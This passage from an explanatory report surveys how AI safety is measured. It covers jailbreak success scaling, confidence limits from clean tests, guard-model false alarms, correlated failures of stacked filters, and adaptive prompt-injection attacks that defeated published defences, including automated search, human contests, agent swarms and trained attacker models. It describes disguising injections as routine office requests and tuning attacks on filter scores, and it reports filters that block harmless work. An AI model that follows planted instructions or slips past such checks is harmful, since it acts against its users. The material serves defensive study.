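The constants a and b are fitted to each model. The left side is zero when every request succeeds, and it shrinks by the same factor each time N is multiplied by ten. For example, if b were 0.3, a success rate of 10% after 100 versions would become 32% after 1,000 and 56% after 10,000. If every request were equally hard, the simple formula would give 65% after 1,000 versions and almost 100% after 10,000. A tester who knows a and b from a modest number of attempts can estimate the success rate of an attacker who makes many more.

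The power law seemed puzzling because, for any single request, the chance that every attempt fails should fall exponentially, much faster than a power law allows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the discrepancy. Individual requests do follow the exponential, but the average follows a power law because a small share of requests have success rates close to zero. These requests keep the average success rate down long after the easy ones have succeeded. This is the flattening described above, and it is regular enough to extrapolate.

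The 2024 success rates are out of date. Current frontier models resist nearly all fixed methods of disguising a request, and most jailbreaks that still work come from attackers who rewrite the request after each refusal. Their success rate changes during the attack, so neither formula applies directly.

### What zero failures can prove

Testers of a good model often find no failures at all. The earlier calculation, which set the chance of n clean trials, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5%, has a shortcut known as the rule of three. Taking logarithms gives:

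n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 20 trials, this approximation gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%. With three trials, it gives a useless 100% instead of 63%, so it is better suited to samples of a few dozen or more.

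In July, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a strong result, but by the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, which could mean many successful attacks on a popular product. Showing that the success rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no successful attacks, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

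The limit rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and about 10.5/n with five. Fable 5.1's five successful attacks in 7,124 runs are therefore compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.15%, twice the measured one. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs cover only 1,804 attacks, about four runs per attack, and runs of the same attack tend to end the same way.

All these limits assume that future inputs resemble the tested ones, but an attacker's inputs may not. Even three million trials without a failure would not rule out a single message that works every time.

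### A million uses a day

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses, even if the failures are not independent. A product with a million uses a day and a failure rate of 0.1% will have 1,000 failures a day on average. At a rate of one in 100,000, it will average ten a day. At one in a million, it will average one a day, and if the failures are independent, at least one will occur on about 63% of days.

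However, the failure rate should be multiplied only by the number of requests in which the failure could occur. A random error, such as copying a confidential price list into a reply, can happen in any conversation that involves the list, but a model can wrongly answer a harmful request only when somebody makes one. Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5 gave a harmless response to 99.71% of harmful test requests, without the extra monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products. If 1% of a million daily requests were harmful, a failure rate of 0.29% would produce 29 harmful answers a day.

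Prompt injection needs an attacker, so the number of attacks matters more than the number of uses. If one in 10,000 uses exposes the agent to a planted instruction, a million uses a day would bring 100 attacks. At Opus 5's rate of 0.4%, one would succeed every two or three days, compared with one every two weeks at Fable 5.1's rate.

These averages don't show how unevenly successful attacks would arrive. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If that email worked at the benchmark's average rate, about four copies would succeed against Opus 5. If the attacker had first found an email that works half the time, it would compromise about 500 agents in a morning.

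## Can a filter catch the occasional bad output?

A product with a million uses a day will give some bad answers even if nobody attacks it. A filter that checks every answer before the user sees it can block many of the bad ones. It will also block some good answers, and because good answers are so much more common, it can easily block more good answers than bad ones.

### How filters decide

The simplest filters are pattern rules, in which ordinary code searches the text for a banned phrase or a run of digits that looks like a credit card number. A slight change to the text can defeat such a rule. Agentic Software Engineering's *Guardrails* describes how researchers renamed variables in French to get the programming assistant Copilot to reproduce public code that its filter should have blocked. A model that changed a few names by chance would also get past such a filter.

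Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, trained a small one on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 prompt injections. It estimates how likely a new text is to contain an injection, which takes about 15 milliseconds. The filter is now called PIGuard, after the title of the published version (*PIGuard*, Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Guard models are larger classifiers. Developers make them by retraining language models, often with several billion parameters, to label text as safe or unsafe. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

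A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge. Guardrails AI's *Prompt Injection Detector* (2025) uses a second model to score a text from 0 to 1, and rejects any text that scores above 0.8. A judge needs no special training, and a developer can change its rules by rewriting its prompt, but it is usually slower than a classifier.

A format check is ordinary code that tests whether an answer has the required form, for example whether a refund order contains an order number and an amount in euros. It reliably catches a missing field but not a wrong amount, so an order to refund €500 instead of €50 passes.

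### Thresholds and rare failures

The right threshold for a classifier depends on how many misses and false positives the developer can accept. The Hugging Face page for *PIGuard onnx*, a repackaged copy of PIGuard, recommends blocking at a probability of 0.9 because the default of 0.5 blocks too much harmless text.

Suppose 100 out of a million outputs are bad. The table uses invented detection and false positive rates to show how one filter might perform at four thresholds.

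| Threshold | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs flagged | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 5% | 99 | 49,995 |
| 0.8 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 |
| 0.95 | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 100 |

A filter that catches 95% of bad outputs and wrongly flags only 1% of good ones sounds accurate, yet fewer than one in 100 of its alarms is true. The reason is that there are 9,999 good outputs for every bad one. If b is the share of outputs that are bad, d the share of bad outputs that the filter catches and f the share of good outputs that it flags, then:

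Share of alarms that are true = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

For half the alarms to be true at a 95% detection rate, the filter could flag only about one good output in 10,500. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 32,000 good outputs without a false alarm to show that the filter meets this limit. Test sets are usually much smaller. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 filters using 300 harmless items in each of their two main tests, and several filters flagged none of them. They calculate that such a filter could still have a false positive rate of up to 1.3%, or about 13,000 false alarms in the example.

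The effect of a false alarm depends on how the developer handles flagged outputs. If the filter blocks them automatically, one user in 100 loses a good answer. If a person spends a minute on each alarm, the 10,094 alarms take 168 hours. A developer can instead send only the flagged outputs to a second, slower filter. If the second filter had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. But both filters may well flag the same harmless text.

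### Tests on ordinary requests and known attacks

*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms. It comes from Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI. The team finished its tests by March 2025, so the platforms may have changed since. It set every filter to its strictest level, used the same language model on all three platforms, and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had worked in earlier research.

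| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked by input filter | Jailbreaks blocked by input filter | Harmful answers missed by output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 53% | 5 of 14 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 91% | 1 of 14 |
| 3 | 13.1% | 92% | 6 of 14 |

Platform 3's input filter caught barely more jailbreaks than Platform 2's but blocked about 20 times as many harmless prompts, most of them mathematics questions. Adjusting a filter's threshold can reduce either missed jailbreaks or wrongly blocked prompts, but only by increasing the other. A better filter can reduce both.

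The last column comes from a separate run with the input filters off. The model itself refused 109 of the jailbreaks, which left 14 harmful answers for the output filters to catch. Platform 3 had the highest detection rate at the input and the lowest at the output, but 14 answers are too few to rank the platforms with confidence.

In a larger and more recent test, Waibl and colleagues ran nearly every filter five times on 1,000 harmful answers and 300 harmless ones.

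| Filter | Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B (small general model) | 96.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (guard model) | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (large general model) | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Lakera Guard (commercial filter) | 93.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (guard model) | 82.3% | 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B (guard model) | 18.0% | 0.0% |

The top three detection rates are too close to rank, but speed and price differ greatly. Qwen3Guard took 0.13 seconds per output and GPT-5.2 took 1.12. At the measured prices, checking a million outputs would cost about $86 with Qwen3Guard and $950 with GPT-5.2. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), an earlier study from the same project, found that general models consistently beat five specialised commercial filters. The best specialised filters have since caught up on plain harmful content.

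General models still did better than specialised filters on known jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues wrapped harmless requests in the same disguises as harmful ones, to see whether the filters reacted to the disguise or to the request. The median specialised filter flagged 50.4% of the harmless requests, while the median general model flagged 14.2%. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. Newer and larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms than their predecessors but did not catch more attacks.

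These results are probably better than a filter would achieve in everyday use, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline items and used fixed attacks, which are easier to detect than attacks adapted to the filter.

A filter may also have seen a public test set, or something very like it, during training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Part of the drop may reflect how Young labelled the new prompts. In one, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a vendor database, which could be fraud or a normal question. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, but it classified only 56.2% of the public prompts correctly.

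The same filter can also perform very differently from one test to another. ShieldGemma 2B caught 18% of harmful requests in *BELLS-O* and 45% in Young's test, where its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the prompt template. In *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guard models, the ShieldGemma models instead blocked far too much. A developer therefore learns more from testing a filter on a few hundred examples of the product's own traffic than from a published ranking.

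### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Li and Liu investigated why prompt injection filters block so much harmless text. They compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary requests, and picked out 113 words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". To build a test set called NotInject, they had a language model write 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, and checked the sentences by hand.

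| Filter | NotInject sentences wrongly flagged | Attacks caught in other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

PromptGuard caught nearly every attack, but it also flagged nearly every harmless sentence. When a user asked whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code, ProtectAI's filter gave most of its attention to the word "ignore" and reported an injection. These filters had learned to associate words like "ignore" with attacks because, in their training data, such words appear mostly in attacks.

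To correct the shortcut in their own filter, Li and Liu fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the filter flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless texts from the flagged tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the filter from scratch. Its false positives on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and it caught slightly more attacks. A standard method for removing such shortcuts reduced false positives about as much, but the resulting filter caught 10 percentage points fewer attacks.

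Newer guard models do better, though some still react to these words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the false positive rate of IBM's Granite rose from 1.8% on sentences with one trigger word to 10.6% on those with three, while Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%. In *BELLS-O*, PIGuard caught 92.1% of prompt injections and flagged only 0.3% of harmless texts. The general models caught at most 69.2% of the injections, but their instructions were to look for harmful content and did not mention injection.

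### How much a second layer adds

Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests, and a filter misses 5% of bad answers. The rate at which bad answers reach users is:

P(bad answer gets through) = P(model fails) × P(filter misses, given that the model failed)

If the model's errors and the filter's errors are independent, a bad output gets through on 1% × 5% = 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. But the 5% comes from a test set, and the filter may do worse on this model's failures. If it misses all of them, the whole 1% gets through.

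Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for cases in between. For two layers that check the same inputs and fail at rates p₁ and p₂:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. With p₁ = 1% and p₂ = 5%, the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | Both layers fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 0.27% |
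| 0.2 | 0.48% |
| 0.3 | 0.70% |
| 0.44 (the highest possible) | 1.00% |

According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, security researchers routinely recommend stacking safeguards, but nobody had measured whether the safeguards fail independently. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 makes failures five times as common as they would be under independence.

In *BELLS-O*, Qwen3Guard missed about 42 of the 1,000 harmful outputs. *BELLS-O* also reports how many outputs only one filter of a pair caught, so we can roughly work out how many both missed.

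| Second filter | Misses alone | Missed by both | Expected if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 57 | about 35 | 2.4 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46 | about 22 | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| Ministral 3B | 39 | about 13 | 1.6 | 0.29 |

A second filter helps, but far less than it would if the filters' errors were independent. Adding GPT-5.2 roughly halves the misses; with independent errors, it would remove more than 95% of them. PolyGuard-Qwen helps least, probably because it and Qwen3Guard are both based on Alibaba's Qwen models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or built on the same base model, share more of their mistakes. Accurate models also tend to share mistakes, even when they come from different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models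 from different companies when they judged which of two answers was better.

Extra layers also add false positives. If a system blocks whatever either filter flags, pairing Qwen3Guard with Ministral gives a false positive rate of at least 6.9%, which is Ministral's rate alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards around a small open model. They estimated from each safeguard's individual results that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%.

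In Unit 42's test, the model gave harmful answers to 14 of the 123 jailbreaks, or 11.4%. An output filter cut that share to between 0.8% and 4.9%, depending on the filter. Two of the three filters still missed more than a third of the harmful answers that got past the model's own refusal training.

### Verdicts that change

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) measured how often language-model judges contradict themselves. Several models classified records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and each model judged each record three times at temperature zero. The rate at which two runs on the same record disagreed ranged from 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.8% for GPT-5.4 mini. The much larger GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same rate as the mini model, at 6.3%. Many of the records were deliberately ambiguous, so the rates on ordinary traffic may be lower.

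By contrast, the accuracy of each filter in *BELLS-O* hardly varied, with a standard deviation of at most 0.74 percentage points over five runs. This is partly because clear-cut items tend to get the same verdict each time, and partly because opposite changes cancel out in an average. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran a judge that compares pairs of answers, and 21.2% of the individual results changed while the overall score moved by about one point at most. A stable average is good enough for ranking models, but a filter acts on each output separately, so its individual decisions need to be stable too.

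Verdicts change between runs mainly in close cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a specialised model that gives a probability for each verdict. Every verdict that changed had an average probability within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) suggests some of this instability is reasonable, because the judge may see the two options as equally safe. Repeating the check and averaging the results makes borderline verdicts steadier but multiplies the cost.

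Rewording can have a larger effect than repetition. In one example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a guard model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." at 0.98 for safety and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." at 0.41. Both are refusals, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would block the second.

They then had a language model paraphrase many answers without changing their meaning, and tested six guard models. When a guard model was confident that the original answer was safe, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict for less than 1% of answers. When it was confident that the original was unsafe, the figure was between 36% and 75%. These percentages are round, so this group probably contained few answers, and an answer counted even if only one of its several paraphrases changed the verdict. Still, a harmful answer that is worded differently on each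 run will sometimes get past these filters by chance.

Pinneri and Louizos retrained the guard models to give all paraphrases of an answer similar scores, which cut changed verdicts by between 45% and 81%. The improvement only partly carried over to unfamiliar styles, such as legal language or pirate talk. In those styles, the retrained 8B versions of Llama Guard and Granite changed their verdicts on confidently safe answers more often than before.

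The wording of a judge's instructions also affects its verdicts. Weng and colleagues rewrote a safety policy without changing its meaning, and human annotators confirmed that the versions were equivalent. Moving the exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the original policy did. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such extra changes. Waibl and colleagues tested three judge prompts and found no single best one. Longer instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to between 86% and 90%.

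Sometimes a filter gives no verdict. In *BELLS-O*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on about a fifth of the input prompts. Young found that two guard models wrote a substantive reply to the harmful prompt instead of classifying it, in 11% and 14% of their responses. A format check can at least detect that the verdict is missing, but the developer has to decide in advance whether a missing verdict means "block" or "allow".

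### Errors that a content filter does not look for

Most of the filters described so far look for harmful content or signs of an attack. Waibl and colleagues state that such filters classify intent and type of content and do not check facts. If a model politely and confidently gives the wrong deadline for a tax return, these filters have nothing to detect.

Groundedness checks deal with part of this problem. They apply when a model answers from documents that the software has given it, such as a company's manuals, and they test whether the documents support the answer. *GSAR* (2026) describes two common methods. One uses a classifier that reads the source and the answer and labels the answer as supported or not. The other splits the answer into single claims, asks a judge about each one, and calculates:

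Groundedness = supported claims / all claims

If the documents support four of an answer's five claims, the score is 0.8. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) note in *Grounding Probes* that checks based on surface wording miss fabrications that paraphrase the source, and that sampling-based methods need extra answers from the model. They instead train a simple classifier on the internal states of a second model as it reads the source and the answer, so checking an answer takes only one pass.

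*HalluGuard* (2025) compares several groundedness checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims. Guessing would score 50%. The checkers scored about 74% to 77% on average, and 82% to 84% on a test set of answers based on retrieved documents. Suppose a checker is right 84% of the time on both kinds of answer, and 20 of 1,000 answers contain an unsupported claim. It would catch about 17 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 157 good answers.

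Automatic correction can damage good answers. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested three ways of repairing answers that a detector had flagged. All three reduced the number of unsupported claims, but the system also edited 83.5% of the answers that the benchmark labeled clean. Only about 40% of what the detector marked as unsupported matched the benchmark's labels. Deleting text reduced errors the most, partly because shorter answers contain less that can be wrong.

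A groundedness check also doesn't test whether the documents are correct, so an answer that faithfully repeats an outdated manual passes. If the model answers from memory, the check has nothing to compare the answer with.

Filters have similar difficulty with wrong actions. If a user asks an agent to move a meeting to Tuesday and it picks the wrong Tuesday, the tool call has a valid date and contains nothing harmful. A judge that sees both the request and the planned action might catch the mistake, but checking plans can disrupt safe tasks even when the filter looks only for danger. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested filters on agents that act in physical surroundings, as robots do. Llama Guard raised false alarms on 2.7% of safe tasks when it checked what the agent perceived, and on 18.4% when it checked the agent's plans. When another filter, EMBGuard,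 checked the plans, the agent completed 45% of safe tasks, compared with 62% without a filter.

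## Do filters hold against attackers who adapt to them?

Most tests of filters use a static test set, a fixed collection of known attacks. These attacks are usually included because they once worked on some model, and developers often train filters on the same or similar attacks. A good score therefore shows that a filter recognises known attacks. But an adaptive attacker studies a product's defence and rewrites the attack until it gets through.

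Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that static tests give a false sense of security. Research on image classifiers had shown this a decade earlier, when variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke newly published defences. Static testing remains common. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a recent comparison of prompt injection filters, assumes an attacker who gets no feedback from the filter and never adapts. It treats adaptive attackers as a separate problem.

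In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences, one at a time, on a small Qwen model. On average, the best static attack on each defence succeeded in 21.7% of scenarios and the best adaptive attack in 41.8%. On a small Llama model, the difference was 11.5 percentage points. However, they ran the static attacks on 420 scenarios and the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had picked as vulnerable, so the choice of scenarios may explain part of the difference.

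### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, attacked 12 published defences and presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

| Family | How it works | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions or markers to the model's input | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
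| Filtering | Checks text with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON |

All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how the defended system responds, keeps the most promising candidates and uses them to write new ones. A gradient attacker uses the model's internals to calculate which tokens to change. A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model trained with a reward for each attack that works. A search attacker has a language model rewrite earlier attempts. The fourth kind of attacker is a person. No defence faced all four, because the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defence.

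An automated search and human attackers both tried to get past the filters. The search used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent handles simulated email, files, chat and travel bookings. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new versions of each attack, and another model rated them from 1 to 10. The search also received the filter's verdict and confidence score, and could make up to 800 attempts per scenario.

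More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes, and according to Nasr and colleagues they beat all 40 challenges. Each challenge combined a user's harmless task with a harmful one that the contestant had to get the agent to carry out. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls live, but they did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. Shorter attacks earned more points, which encouraged people to keep refining attacks that already worked.

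### What happened to the filters

In the table, an attack counts as successful in a scenario if at least one attempt works. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Filter | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
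| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

Most of the 12 defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Against the search attacker, three of the four filters failed in at least 90% of scenarios when they protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attack success rates were mostly lower with GPT-5 Mini, but much of that resistance came from the model itself. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios on GPT-5 Mini without a filter, and the rate was the same with PromptGuard. The rate was 81% with Protect AI's filter, but this doesn't mean the filter helped the attacker, because the researchers left out some scenarios that were impossible with it.

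PIGuard did best. It stopped every static attack, but the search attacker got through in 71% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%, although it had flagged very little harmless text in some earlier tests. One likely reason for the drop is that an agent reads several pieces of text per task, and a single false positive can stop the task. If a filter wrongly flagged 12% of harmless tool results, a task with five of them would avoid a false positive only 53% of the time.

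The other families of defenses did no better. Spotlighting marks parts of the input to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded against it in as few as 1% of scenarios, but the search attacker succeeded in 99% on three of the four models tested and in 47% on GPT-5 Mini. AgentDojo's static attacks reportedly succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while the search attacker succeeded 96% of the time. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls, because planted text must then have caused them. On a Llama model, the search attacker beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without details of its design and in 95% with them.

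### People against automated search

The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios it shared with the contest, while at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours people, because up to 500 of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

The contest also shows why the success rate per attempt is a poor measure of a filter. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of attempts succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to have caused that increase. Different people made these attempts, and some may have reused attacks that had worked on the undefended version. The choice of model mattered more than the filter in this contest. On GPT-5, the success rate rounded to 0.0% with or without Protect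 AI's filter, meaning fewer than one attempt in 2,000 worked.

### Attacks that look like office work

Many successful injections contained nothing obviously malicious. Some presented the harmful action as a step that company policy required before the agent could finish the user's task. Others looked like a note from an event organiser or a routine request to log a change. Offices send messages like these every day, and an agent often has to act on them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the filters could not flag this text, especially out of context, without many more false positives.

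Suppose an email says that staff must copy the records office on every contract. A filter that reads only the email cannot determine whether this is an attack, because that depends on who wrote it, whether the policy exists and who receives mail at the records office's supposed address.

He and colleagues similarly criticise every defence they tested for judging whether text resembles an injection rather than whether the agent's next action serves the user's request. Attackers can reword the text in many ways without changing the action they want the agent to take. A check that compares the action with the user's request is harder to avoid by rewording, though attackers can still try to make a harmful action look like part of the task.

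### How strong should the assumed attacker be?

The search attacker could see the filter's scores, which someone who emails a planted instruction to a stranger's assistant normally can't. But anyone can download the Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard filters and run a private copy to see the scores. The contestants succeeded without seeing any scores, although they could watch the agent work.

Successful searches typically needed far fewer than 800 attempts. The median was between 21 and 46 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the filter, and between 45 and 82 on GPT-5 Mini. Most searches stopped making progress after 100 to 200 attempts. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that ordinary AI coding assistants can do similar work. The assistants read the code of three defences, including Data Sentinel and MELON, and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

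Nasr and colleagues defend their assumption that the attacker is well funded. They wanted to know whether each defence works at all, and did not try to measure how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows a system's design and has plenty of computing power. A filter that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics chips fails this standard, while good encryption meets it because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can manage.

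*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) assumes a more limited attacker. It gives competing jailbreak methods the same number of queries, because queries cost money and a run of suspicious ones may lead to detection. This is a sensible way to compare defences, and a company estimating how many attacks it will face also has to consider what they cost. But assuming a limited budget is risky when a single success would be disastrous, or when an attacker can spread the cost of one search over many victims.

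Nasr and colleagues mostly tested defences one at a time, whereas companies usually combine several. They report that their attacks also got past combinations, and some of their figures support this. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injections. With PIGuard in front of it, the search succeeded in 64% of scenarios, compared with 61% for ordinary Llama behind the same filter. With Protect AI's filter, the figure was 94% for both models. So the extra training added no protection once either filter was in place. These results don't rule out a better combination, such as a filter with a limit on what the agent may do.

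The study's models are also old, and its results may not carry over to newer ones. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested a similar automated attack that learns from the target's responses. The attack succeeded in 45.2% of cases on a small Qwen model and about 5% on GPT-5. Attacks developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5, so an attacker needed access to the target itself, but for a popular commercial model a subscription may be enough.

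Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their static test supports this for only two of the four filters. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard reduced the success rate of a well-known attack from 30% of scenarios to zero, and Protect AI's filter halved it. PromptGuard and Model Armor made almost no difference.

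### Learning from each failure

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains from adapting. Its benchmark, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), has 21 scenarios in which the attacker controls part of what a model reads. In one, the model summarises the reviews of a scientific paper, and the attacker writes the reply to the reviewers. The attacker is also a language model. It gets up to 15 rounds and can change its approach after seeing each response, while the defending model starts afresh every round. The benchmark uses no filters, so the results measure the models' own resistance.

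| Defending model | Attacks succeeded in round 1 | Attacks succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The percentages are shares of 315 contests per model. All three models would have looked nearly perfect in a conventional test with a single attempt. The attackers' success rate was still rising at round 15, so a longer test would probably have found more failures. The abstract that Jain and colleagues submitted to ICML gave slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

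Extra attempts would raise the success rate even if the attacker learned nothing. To separate the effect of learning from that of extra attempts, Jain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 15 attempts in every contest. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the model's responses won 13 of 36 contests, while one without this history won none.

Letting the model remember earlier attempts can also help the defender. In another experiment, an attacker won 57% of contests when the model forgot each attempt and 31% when it remembered them. Many products can't use this defence, because an attacker can open a new conversation. A paragraph telling the model to distrust later text that contradicts earlier text reduced successful attacks from 41% to 26%. It stopped every attack that relied on a false claim of authority in two of the scenarios, but it did nothing to stop the models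 from revealing a previous user's password.

The researchers also replayed successful attacks unchanged. The attacks worked again on the same model in 67% of trials and on a different model in only 12%. But attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. Dziemian and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their contest.

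### Stronger models make stronger attackers

An adaptive test can also go out of date, because its result depends on the attacker available at the time. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built an attacker from 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents test attacks on the target, post notes for one another and build on the best attempts so far. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the agents succeeded within 150 queries when run on different Gemini models.

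| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |

Gemini 4 Argon would have looked immune if it had been tested only against the two weaker attackers. When it attacked itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios, and in 34% when the agents could use their full budget of up to 320 queries. The attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the agent was booking a tutor. The test therefore measures whether a model follows planted instructions, and a model that follows harmless ones might still refuse a request to steal data.

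The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, ran these tests with the company's separate filters and other outside defences switched off. In a smaller test, they left the defences on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's public service. A weaker version of the attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries, compared with 2 of 80 for an existing automated attack. The researchers did not run a matching test without the defences, so it is unclear how much the defences helped.

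OpenAI trained a model to attack other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red* how the attacker and a group of defending models improved by training against each other. They tried to make the setup realistic by letting the attacker change only one tool result or a few unimportant files, and by limiting its queries. However, the attacker often sees the probabilities that the defending model gives to each token, which an outsider usually can't see.

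GPT-Red found more working attacks than human contestants had in scenarios from the contest described by Dziemian and colleagues, whereas in the 2025 study people had beaten the automated search. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, its most resistant model at the time, but Wallace and colleagues still say robustness is far from solved.

### Defences that have held so far

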